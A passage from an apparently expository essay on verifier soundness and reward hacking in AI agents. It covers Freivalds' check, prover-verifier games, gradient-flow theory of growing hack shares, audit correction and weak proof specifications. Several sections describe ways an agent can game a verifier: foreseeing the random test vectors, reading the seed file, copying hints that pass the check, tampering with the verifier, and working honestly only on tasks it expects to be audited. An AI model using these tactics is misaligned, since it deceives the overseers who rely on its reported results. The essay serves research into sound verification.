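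Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry D_jk. The verifier accepts only if every entry of Dt is zero, including the one in row j. Hold every coordinate of t fixed except the k-th. Switching that coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the entry in row j by D_jk, so at most one of the two settings makes that entry zero. Both settings are equally likely, so no false product passes with probability above 1/2.

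With 20 independent random vectors, an incorrect matrix product C passes all the tests with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, while recomputing the product takes a billion. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at C, so the bound is the same for an honest mistake, a deliberate fake and an output that training happened to favour.

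However, *Maverick* (2026), which uses the check to verify outsourced language-model computations, notes that it saves no work when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, because the check then takes about as much computation as the multiplication.

The proof also requires the agent to fix C before it can know t. If it can foresee that t will be (1, 1), it can add 5 to one entry in a row and subtract 5 from the entry beside it. The matrix [9 −1; 10 8] is wrong, but Ct is (8, 18), exactly as for the correct product. More tests don't help if the agent can foresee them all. When the matrices have more than 20 columns, then for any 20 vectors the agent knows in advance, there is some error that all 20 will miss, and the chance of passing rises from one in a million to certainty. The agent can likewise predict the "random" lists in a test suite if they are drawn from a seed stored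 in a file it can read.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a secure-computing design that can include Freivalds' check. The design freezes the candidate product before it derives the check's vectors. It also ties the check to the stored matrices, since a system could otherwise verify one product and then use another.

### Average accuracy and guarantees for every input

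Most verifiers come with an accuracy figure instead of a bound of this kind. Suppose a developer samples an agent's outputs and finds that the verifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000. If the agent makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that the verifier wrongly accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 20 fresh Freivalds tests per attempt, the chance of accepting any of 1,000 false products is below 0.1%, even if the agent studies every rejection before trying again.

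Search and training can cause more trouble than independent attempts because they change which outputs the agent produces. The figure of one in 1,000 describes the outputs the developer sampled, and it may not hold after such a change. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make this point about AI judges, which agree well with human preferences overall but favour some answers for their length or position. They would count such a judge's verdict as evidence only if the judge's chance of passing a false claim had a known upper limit for every strategy the agent might use.

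*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) combines an average-case guarantee for the model with a worst-case guarantee for the verifier. Average accuracy over many inputs gives no assurance about any particular input, so the paper proposes Self-Proving models, which give an answer and then prove it correct to a verification algorithm through an interactive proof. A Self-Proving model answers correctly and proves its answer on most inputs from some distribution. The verifier's soundness holds for every input, so no model can convince it of a wrong answer except with a small probability, called the soundness error. A user therefore sometimes gets no proven answer, but almost never gets a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

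One of the two training methods rewards the model when the verifier accepts, much as RLVR does. This is far safer with a sound verifier, because it almost never accepts a wrong answer.

The verification algorithm has to exist beforehand, so the method only works on problems with a known proof system. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instead considers verifiers learned from examples, and sets a standard between the average case and the worst case. On most problems from a given distribution, a "trustable" verifier must reject every false piece of reasoning, even if it looks nothing like the training examples. The verifier is allowed to reject some correct reasoning as well.

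### Training a verifier against a dishonest prover

In the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues, two neural networks train together. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, which is more powerful, earns reward when the verifier answers yes, even when the correct answer is no. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

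Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the problem appears. Reaching an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, guarantees a sound and complete protocol only if the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative. In effect, the designer has to plan for an agent that already knows the verifier's strategy.

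The researchers also trained verifiers alongside fully cooperative provers, and those verifiers were easy to deceive. Verifiers trained in the adversarial game resisted deception even when the researchers froze them and optimised messages directly against them. The tasks were small, but this is direct evidence that assuming honesty can produce a fragile verifier.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to language models solving grade-school math problems. One prover model is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns reward for convincing correct solutions when helpful and for convincing wrong ones when sneaky, while a smaller model learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Since the same model can play both roles, its good conduct under one prompt shows little about its conduct under another.

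Their formal definition of soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover in the same model family. In the experiments, they require only a low false-acceptance rate on wrong solutions that limited optimisation can find and that stay fairly close to honest ones. They explain that nobody can expect perfect soundness from neural networks, or from people, in informal domains.

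By this relaxed standard the training worked, and the verifiers became harder to fool from round to round. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful solutions. But they got worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training also made the prover better at misleading humans.

The helpful prover lost some accuracy in becoming clearer, which Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss in small models by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in checkable form. Their system got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

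### One agent and few human judgements

Classical formal proofs need a precisely defined computation, but many tasks depend on human judgement along the way. One proposal for such tasks is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. The paper's protocols use a single agent and do not assume that it is truthful.

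In their model, the agent carries out a long computation that sometimes consults an oracle, meaning a source of answers such as a human expert or a database. The verifier should get by with far fewer consultations. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) had shown that this is impossible in general. If the result hinges on every single answer, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore concentrate on robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. (They have another protocol for oracles with a strong algebraic structure.)

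Suppose a contract review combines 1,000 expert judgements, and its conclusion can change only if more than 5% are wrong. A false conclusion then requires more than 50 false judgements, and 90 random spot checks would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The actual protocols are more elaborate, because the agent could also misreport which questions were part of the computation. For example, when later questions depend on earlier answers, the agent has to send checksums of its record at the start so that it can't change the record afterwards.

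Spot checks are weak without robustness. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, of which a bad schedule may violate only one. If a reviewer checks one random requirement at a time and sometimes makes a mistake, it takes 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, so going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

Chen and colleagues prove some of their protocols sound against agents with unlimited computing power, and others only against agents with a realistic amount, so the meaning of "every agent" depends on the protocol. In all of the protocols, the oracle's answers define what is correct, so if the experts share a mistaken belief, the verifier will accept work that agrees with it.

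### The cost of soundness

One objection to requiring soundness is that it can greatly increase the number of mistakes a verifier makes while learning. In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a learner starts with a set H of candidate verifiers for step-by-step reasoning, one of which is correct. It judges pieces of reasoning one at a time, and an expert gives the correct answer after each judgement. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most about log₂|H| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. But for some sets H, a learner that must never accept a false step may make |H| − 1 mistakes. With 1,024 candidates, that is 1,023 mistakes, compared with at most about 10.

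The gap is clear when each candidate forbids one step and allows all others. A sound learner must reject any step that a surviving candidate forbids, and each needless rejection eliminates only one candidate. A learner that accepts every step makes only one mistake, because that mistake reveals which step is forbidden.

However, all of the sound learner's mistakes are false rejections. Balcan and colleagues argue that these are often less harmful, since the system can ask for another attempt, whereas later steps may build on an accepted error. The false rejections also come from having to learn the verifier, which Freivalds' check does not require. For cases in between, Balcan and colleagues let the designer decide in advance how many false acceptances to allow. Allowing one reduces the worst case for their hard set from |H| − 1 mistakes to one. This depends on the expert who reveals each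 mistake. Without that correction, the learner could keep accepting the same forbidden step, and an agent that had found it could use it every time.

When people carry out checks by hand, each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting correct work by accident. Zhang and colleagues modelled a person with a fixed amount of effort for Freivalds checks. Under their assumptions, the person had to run exactly five checks to guarantee at most 5% false acceptances and a pass rate of at least 90% for correct products. Four checks were too few to meet the first target, and six were too many to meet the second.

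### Tasks that may have no sound verifier

Much of what people want from agents, such as research reports or advice, has no formal definition of correctness. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy, and worry most about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Requiring a verifier to be sound seems meaningless for these tasks, since nobody can say what would count as a false acceptance.

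Copying the form of an interactive proof does not carry over its formal guarantees, as Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) state in *Trust but Verify*. They had one off-the-shelf language model defend an answer while another challenged it. In their main experiment, on graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 84% of the answers that the second model accepted without revision were correct. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs of models accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones.

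This objection largely succeeds for the fuzzy part of a task, where more distrust will not supply the missing definition of good work. But many such tasks also contain parts with a definite answer. A program can check that the quotations in a report match their sources and that its figures add up, whoever wrote it. For the rest, dropping the assumption of honesty still means that people should measure a verifier's false acceptances under deliberate attack, as Kirchner and colleagues did, though surviving every attack so far does not make a verifier sound.

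### Training for honesty

A verifier catches only what it checks, while an honest and careful agent would raise the question of repeated numbers unprompted. Training agents to be honest might therefore protect the unwritten requirements that no verifier covers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what it would take to rely on such training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, here an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent trains by debate, under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. Its developers would have to defend four claims:

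- Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
- Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

In this sketch, Buhl and colleagues try to derive the agent's honesty from its training rather than assume it. To do so, they need evidence that the agent did not deliberately avoid strategies that would have earned it more reward. They say that nobody yet knows how to get such evidence robustly, and that a strong argument of this kind is not currently possible. Even a finished safety case would limit only the share of wrong outputs, so they restrict it to settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

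In those settings, honesty training may well achieve more than a stricter verifier could. Bowkis and colleagues expect review to miss many errors in fuzzy work, and conclude that agents must learn to do such work reliably. The objection therefore supports honesty training, but it is a poor reason to weaken the verifier. Honesty training reduces the number of false outputs that reach the check, and soundness limits how many get through if the training has failed. To find out whether it has failed, developers need a check that doesn't rely on the agent's word.

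### Agents that only follow their reward

Calling the agent an adversary may also be inaccurate. If the fault lies in the task, as Krakovna and colleagues held, then "reward hacking" is a misnomer for doing exactly what training rewarded. The agent may have had no way to learn that its developers disliked its solution, because every signal it received was approval. Developers who treat it as an enemy will patch one exploit after another while the optimisation they are working against keeps getting stronger. They may also overlook simpler causes, such as an impossible task where only cheating earns any reward.

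This description is often right, but it doesn't refute any of the four premises. Soundness also covers a policy that merely follows its reward, and the premise about selection describes exactly that kind of policy.

The objection is more convincing as advice about what to do next. Developers can repair faulty tasks, and they can let an agent report that a task is impossible instead of forcing it to choose between cheating and failure. They also need to check these reports, for instance by confirming that a file the agent calls missing is actually missing. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for such reports will learn to file false ones.

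## What can be proved about optimising against an imperfect verifier

Most verifiers are not sound, but developers still train agents against them. A few mathematical results show when this training makes the agents' work worse, and how much a developer can learn about the decline from the verdicts alone.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the warning in Goodhart's law into a definition. They compare policies, where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each possible answer. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward that policy π earns and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

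J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. This proxy reward is higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the conflict disappears, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The conflict returns if the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the attic on a random half of days earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen every day, but gets half as much cleaning done.

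The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the available policies contain an open set, meaning that around some policy, every sufficiently small change in the action probabilities gives another available policy. Then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, because they also contain an open set.

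A single accepted error can make a verifier hackable in this sense. Suppose a task has one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts (the hack), and one wrong answer that it rejects. An agent that gives the correct answer half the time and the rejected answer otherwise has 50% acceptance and 50% correctness. If it instead gives the hack 60% of the time and the rejected answer otherwise, acceptance rises to 60% and correctness drops to zero.

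If the agent must always give the same answer, only three policies remain. The verifier scores the correct answer and the hack equally, and both above the rejected answer, while the true reward scores the correct answer highest and the other two equally. The verifier and the true reward therefore never rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that such harmless proxies exist for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line.

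The main theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but a particular training run may never move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. The theorem also may not apply to a language model, which has far fewer parameters than possible answers and so can't make every small change to its answer probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

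### Why hard tasks have a larger hacked share

Suppose that 10% of an agent's samples are correct and another 1% are wrong but accepted. The verifier accepts 11% of the samples, so the hacked share of accepted samples is 1/11, or about 9%. If only 0.1% of samples are correct on a harder task and accepted errors stay at 1%, the hacked share is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The share rises because correct samples are rarer, even though the verifier and the agent's rate of hacking are unchanged.

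In practice, the rate of hacking may rise too as tasks get harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two puzzles, each with five difficulty levels and planted ways to cheat. For most models and games, the models cheated more often as the game got harder.

Repeated sampling doesn't change the share of hacks among any single task's accepted answers, but it changes which tasks contribute accepted answers. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. With one attempt per task, 17% of the accepted answers are hacks. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually yields an accepted answer, so the hard tasks count as much as the easy ones and the share of hacks rises to 50%.

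Stroebl and colleagues measured the harm from this effect on a programming benchmark by giving credit for correct programs and subtracting a penalty for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For a weak model, the best number could be zero if the penalty for an error was larger than the credit for a correct program.

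### When training raises the hacked share

Training changes the agent, so it can change the hacked share of a single task. Moya and colleagues work out when that share rises by modelling training as gradient flow, an idealised process in which the agent's parameters move continuously, without sampling noise, in the direction that raises acceptance fastest.

Let p_G, p_H and p_N be the probabilities that the agent produces correct work, a hack or rejected work. The acceptance probability is p = p_G + p_H, which is also the average reward, and the hacked share of accepted work is q = p_H/p. The mathematics is simpler for the log odds of hacking, z = log(p_H/p_G), which rises exactly when q does. z is zero when half of the accepted work is hacked, about −2.3 for the easy task above and about +2.3 for the hard one.

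Each group also has an average score, written s_G, s_H or s_N. This is a vector that points in the direction in which a change of parameters raises the log of that group's probability fastest. Moya and colleagues show that

dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The hacked share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

The term q‖s_H − s_G‖² is called hack bias. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted work, so the more common they are, the harder training pushes towards them. Hack bias is never negative. It is zero only if there are no hacks or if hacks and correct work have the same average score, in which case training cannot shift the balance between them.

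The other term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct work over rejected work also favour hacks over correct work. For example, if most rejected sorting programs are long and crash, training favours short, simple programs, and a lookup table may be shorter and simpler than a real sort. Leakage can also be negative, as when most rejected programs are botched lookup tables and training moves the agent away from lookup tables in general, including those that pass.

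A rising hacked share does not always mean falling correctness, because the agent may also be turning rejected work into correct work. Since p_G = p(1 − q), correctness falls exactly when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted work shifts towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. If the inequality holds at any moment, training passes through two policies that fit Skalse and colleagues' definition, where the later policy is better on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

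### The simplest case

Suppose again that the agent has one possible answer of each kind, now with a separate parameter for each. A softmax turns the parameters into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. In this case, s_H − s_G is +1 for the hack's parameter and −1 for the correct answer's, while s_G − s_N is +1 for the correct answer's and −1 for the rejected answer's. Leakage is therefore always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so

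dz/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The hacked share grows only once hacks make up more than half of the accepted work. The table shows three starting points, with values calculated from Moya and colleagues' formulas, not from their experiments. The last three columns are rates of change in probability per unit of training time.

| Correct / hacks / rejected | Hacked share | Gain from rising acceptance | Loss from shift to hacks | Net change in correctness |
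|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 10% / 50% | 20%, falling | 0.084 | −0.012 | +0.096 |
| 10% / 50% / 40% | 83%, rising | 0.0165 | 0.0133 | +0.0032 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 89%, rising | 0.0016 | 0.0062 | −0.0046 |

At 10% correct and 50% hacks, correctness still rises, although hacks are growing faster, because enough rejected work remains to be converted. At 10% correct and 80% hacks, little rejected work remains, and correctness falls. By the same formulas, the rise in the middle row ends when acceptance reaches about 66%, with correctness only slightly above 10%, and correctness then declines.

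In this model, the difficulty of a task can determine the outcome of training. Training eliminates hacks on the easy task because the hacked share starts at 9%, and entrenches them on the hard task because the share starts at 91%.

The threshold of one half depends on there being only one correct answer and one hack. Suppose instead that there are ten correct sorting programs, each with a probability of 4%, and one hack, a lookup table with a probability of 10%. Hacks make up 20% of accepted answers, but the same kind of calculation shows that this share grows, because training reinforces each accepted answer in proportion to its probability. A single hack can therefore gain on correct work that is spread over many answers. Real networks also share parameters between answers, which can move the threshold in either direction.

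### Experiments on the growth of hacking

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory on contextual bandits, small problems in which an agent sees a prompt, picks a response from a fixed list and immediately receives a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses. The agent had only four parameters, shared by all the responses, and the verifier initially accepted two thirds of its choices. Here the expression in square brackets starts at 4q − 1, so the initial threshold is a quarter instead of a half.

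Acceptance and correctness rose together when the initial hacked share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, much as it does when developers overoptimise a learned reward model. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. Replacing the four-parameter policy with a small neural network gave the same pattern.

Two training runs with the same verifier and the same initial hacked share can still end very differently, depending on the features of the rejected responses. Moya and colleagues kept the initial hacked share at 30% and changed only those features, which changed the leakage. Correctness began to fall almost at once when leakage was positive, but rose for the whole run when leakage was strongly negative.

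They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with ordinary sampled updates instead of gradient flow. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with errors in the first ten digits but the correct last two, so copying it was a hack that passed the verifier. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

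After 20 rounds of GRPO, average acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs, and again in five runs with a different fine-tuning mixture. This shows that the predicted effect can occur outside the idealised setting. But the researchers had put the hack in every prompt and taught the model to use it, so the experiment does not measure how often correctness would collapse without those steps.

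The damage also depended on the model being able to learn which wrong answers pass. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a verifier that errs at random, accepting every wrong answer with the same probability. What matters then is J, the acceptance rate of correct work minus the acceptance rate of wrong work. If w is the share of wrong answers, training with GRPO changes it at the rate

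dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, provided the model gives some correct answers to begin with, and verifier errors only slow this down. When J is zero, the model does not systematically improve, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. The verifier of the hundred sorting attempts accepted 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so J was 0.75. If those errors were random, training would succeed.

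In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, the verifier accepted all correct answers and, at the start, about 56% of wrong ones. J, the difference between those two rates, was therefore about 0.44, and the model should have learned the task if the errors had been random. It failed because the errors followed a pattern it could learn, since the verifier always accepted a copied hint. As the model copied more hints, J fell below 0.01. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their review that an error's structure matters more than its rate, and that the worst errors are false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger.

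### What the training record cannot reveal

In the language-model experiment, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see correctness collapse. A developer with only the verifier would have seen acceptance rise to 99.4%. Moya and colleagues ask what that developer could learn from the complete training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter value and gradient. They prove three limits on what the record can reveal, each by changing which accepted answers count as correct while keeping the verdicts the same.

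The training record can't show whether there are any hacks at all. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, the same initial model and the same random choices in training, but every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are hacks in the other. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, not on whether the answers are actually correct, so the model produces the same answers and receives the same rewards and updates in both worlds. The records are therefore identical, and any alarm based on them goes off as often when there are no hacks as when there are.

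Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them. Suppose one world contains both correct work and hacks, and a second world has identical records but with the two groups swapped, so that every accepted answer that is correct in one world is a hack in the other. Because the records are identical, a monitor that labels a given accepted answer must give it the same label in both worlds, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. Its chance of error is therefore at least 50% in at least one of the two worlds.

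Moya and colleagues define selective control as lowering the probability of hacks without lowering the probability of correct work. This doesn't require identifying every hack, but the same swap shows that it can't be guaranteed. A controller that sees only the record makes the same adjustment in both worlds, and an adjustment that reduces hacks in one reduces correct work in the other.

A common safeguard is a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, which limits how much more often it can hack than the reference model does. If K is the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart their answer probabilities are, their probabilities of hacking differ by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.02, the difference is at most ten percentage points. The penalty can also hold the model back from correct work that the reference model rarely produces.

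*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proved a related result for agents whose observed reward may be false. Unless something limits how the reward can be corrupted, no agent can guarantee good performance. For example, a robot that gets high reward for standing in the shower may suspect that this reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes instead could just as well be the false one.

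These proofs are short largely because they assume that any set of accepted answers might be the correct one. People usually know more than that. Anyone who reads the lookup table can see that it does not sort, which rules out the possibility that the lookup table is right and the real sorting function is wrong. Moya and colleagues state that their results do not mean every monitor fails on every task. A monitor can work if it draws on knowledge of the task, but its guarantee is then only as good as that knowledge. Logging more of the same training data does not strengthen the guarantee.

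Asking more verifiers of the same kind may not help either. Iyengar derives the condition under which a majority vote of several judges makes accepted answers less reliable than a single judge does: voting must raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose a third of wrong answers each fool 80% of judges, the rest fool none, and each correct answer convinces 90% of judges. A vote among very many judges then raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 27% to 33%, a factor of 1.25, and that of correct answers from 90% to 100%, a factor of 1.11. Iyengar found that real AI judges met this condition on MATH-500 mathematics problems but not on GPQA science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

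### How audits break the limit

An audit, as Moya and colleagues define it, reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. One audit is enough to distinguish the two swapped worlds, because the audited answer is correct in one and a hack in the other. Each further audit rules out more of the worlds that fit the verdicts.

The developer then has to use the labels without harming correct work. Moving the parameters in the direction that makes the audited hacks less likely can also make correct answers less likely, because hacks and correct answers share parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, and call the result projected audit correction. At the moment it is applied, this correction does not change how fast acceptance grows. Since accepted work consists only of hacks and correct work, any probability that the correction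 takes from hacks must go to correct work.

They prove that this achieves selective control if the audits cover all the hacks that the model produces and the correction is stronger than the pull towards hacks from the verifier's reward. They also bound the hacked share over time:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the correction strength set by the developer, κ measures how effectively the correction acts on hacks, and D is the maximum pressure towards hacking from training. The initial hacked share decays exponentially, but steady pressure can sustain hacking at a level of up to D/(4λκ). Doubling λ halves this upper limit if D and κ stay the same.

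Full coverage is sufficient but not always necessary, because auditing some hacks can also suppress others that resemble them. A developer can audit a random sample of accepted answers and weight each hack found by one over its chance of being audited. If a quarter of the answers are audited, for example, each hack found gets a weight of four. On average, this gives the same correction as auditing everything, though with more noise.

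In the bandit with the neural policy, training on the verifier alone made hacks more likely, as did a method that penalises large reward gradients. Audit correction without the projection at first reduced both hacks and correct work, while the projected version reduced hacks and increased correct work. But the final probability of hacking remained high when the audits covered only a small fraction of the hacks.

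The results in the language model, after the same 20 rounds of training, were:

| Training | Answers audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With unprojected correction | all accepted | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With projected correction | all accepted | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
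| With unprojected correction | a quarter of accepted | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| With projected correction | a quarter of accepted | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The labels accounted for nearly all of the difference in results. GRPO alone and GRPO with audits both ended with acceptance close to 100%, so a developer could not have used the verifier's score to tell which model had learned the task. The projection sped up learning but brought no lasting benefit here. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

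Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. So few were enough partly because the task had one dominant hack that every batch was likely to contain. A random sample of 72 accepted answers has a 49% chance of missing a hack that makes up 1% of them. The audits were also free of errors, because a program could compute the right answer. For a research report or a large program, auditing takes an expert's time, and the expert can be wrong.

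### What the assumptions leave out

Moya and colleagues' theory leaves out false rejections. When a real verifier rejects correct work, training gives that work no reward and may eliminate it, so total correctness can fall even as hacks become rarer. The growth condition still describes the balance within accepted work, and the three limits still hold, but the guarantee for audit correction holds only with a further condition on the rejected correct work.

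The theory also assumes that the verifier and the mix of tasks stay fixed. In practice, developers add tests, retrain judges and move to harder tasks during training. A new test can make the verifier reject a hack it used to accept, and harder tasks can raise the hacked share even if the agent hasn't changed.

Gradient flow is a milder simplification. When Moya and colleagues trained the bandits in discrete steps, acceptance, correctness and the hacked share stayed within about 0.01 of the continuous version even at the highest learning rate they tried. Those steps used exact gradients, which nobody has for a large language model. The condition for growth also applies only to the agent's current state, so a developer can't use it at the start of a long run to predict how the run will end.

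The theory also leaves out an agent that reasons about the verifier. In the model, the set of hacks is fixed and training only changes how often the agent produces each one. A hack with almost no initial probability therefore takes a long time to become common. An agent that can read the test file might write the same hack on its first attempt, and an agent that tampers with the verifier changes which answers it accepts. An agent that can tell which tasks will be audited could do honest work on those and hack the rest. Choosing the audits at random after the agent has submitted its work prevents this, as the late random draw does in Freivalds' check.

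## Exact proof checkers and incomplete specifications

In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, copied hints passed because the verifier checked only two of the twelve digits. A proof checker checks every step of a proof, so far fewer errors go unchecked. Most of the errors it still accepts come from the specification, which makes proof checkers useful for studying ambiguity in isolation.

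### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. No matter how an agent arrives at a proof, Lean turns it into a formal expression, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step obeys the rules of Lean's logic. Dafny and Verus do a similar job for software. The programmer gives each function preconditions, which define the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the function meets its postconditions on every allowed input, whereas a test suite checks only a few.

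When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. Lean accepts axioms without proof. Three are standard, and according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a user can list all the axioms behind a theorem to see whether it relies on any others. This guarantee is a form of soundness, but it covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what people meant.

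*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no agent can prove it. A statement that is too weak is more useful to an agent. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how the AI prover Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

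A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its assumptions. If a sorting function only has to work on lists that are strictly ascending and contain a repeated number, every function meets the specification, because no such list exists. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which uses Lean to check claims about games, tested six theorems with impossible assumptions or no starting states. Lean's kernel doesn't reject such theorems, but a separate audit of the statements flagged all six.

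The specification may leave out a property that matters. An agent may also add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove, or exploit a bug in software that the checker trusts.

### The empty list

Suppose a sorting function's only postcondition is that the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. GenProg's repaired program passed its tests the same way, but this function would also have a valid proof. Adding "and is a rearrangement of the input" to the postcondition rules out this function, along with the lookup table and the duplicate-dropping function.

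Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define how completely a specification determines a function's output. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. It is infeasible if it allows no output for some input, and vacuous if there are no allowed inputs at all. The table applies these definitions to sorting, with lists of whole numbers as inputs:

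| Postcondition | Outputs allowed for [2, 2, 1] | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | [], [7], [1, 2], [1, 2, 2] and infinitely many others | Weak |
| Ascending order, containing every input number and no others | [1, 2], [1, 2, 2], [1, 1, 2] and infinitely many others | Weak |
| Ascending order and a rearrangement of the input | [1, 2, 2] | Strong |
| Strictly ascending order and a rearrangement of the input | None | Infeasible |
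| Descending order and a rearrangement of the input | [2, 2, 1] | Strong |

The specification in the second row still allows the function that drops duplicates. The last row shows that a strong specification can require the wrong output. A weak specification can be exactly what the user needs if several outputs are acceptable. For example, a shop that sorts its customers by age may not care which of two 30-year-olds comes first.

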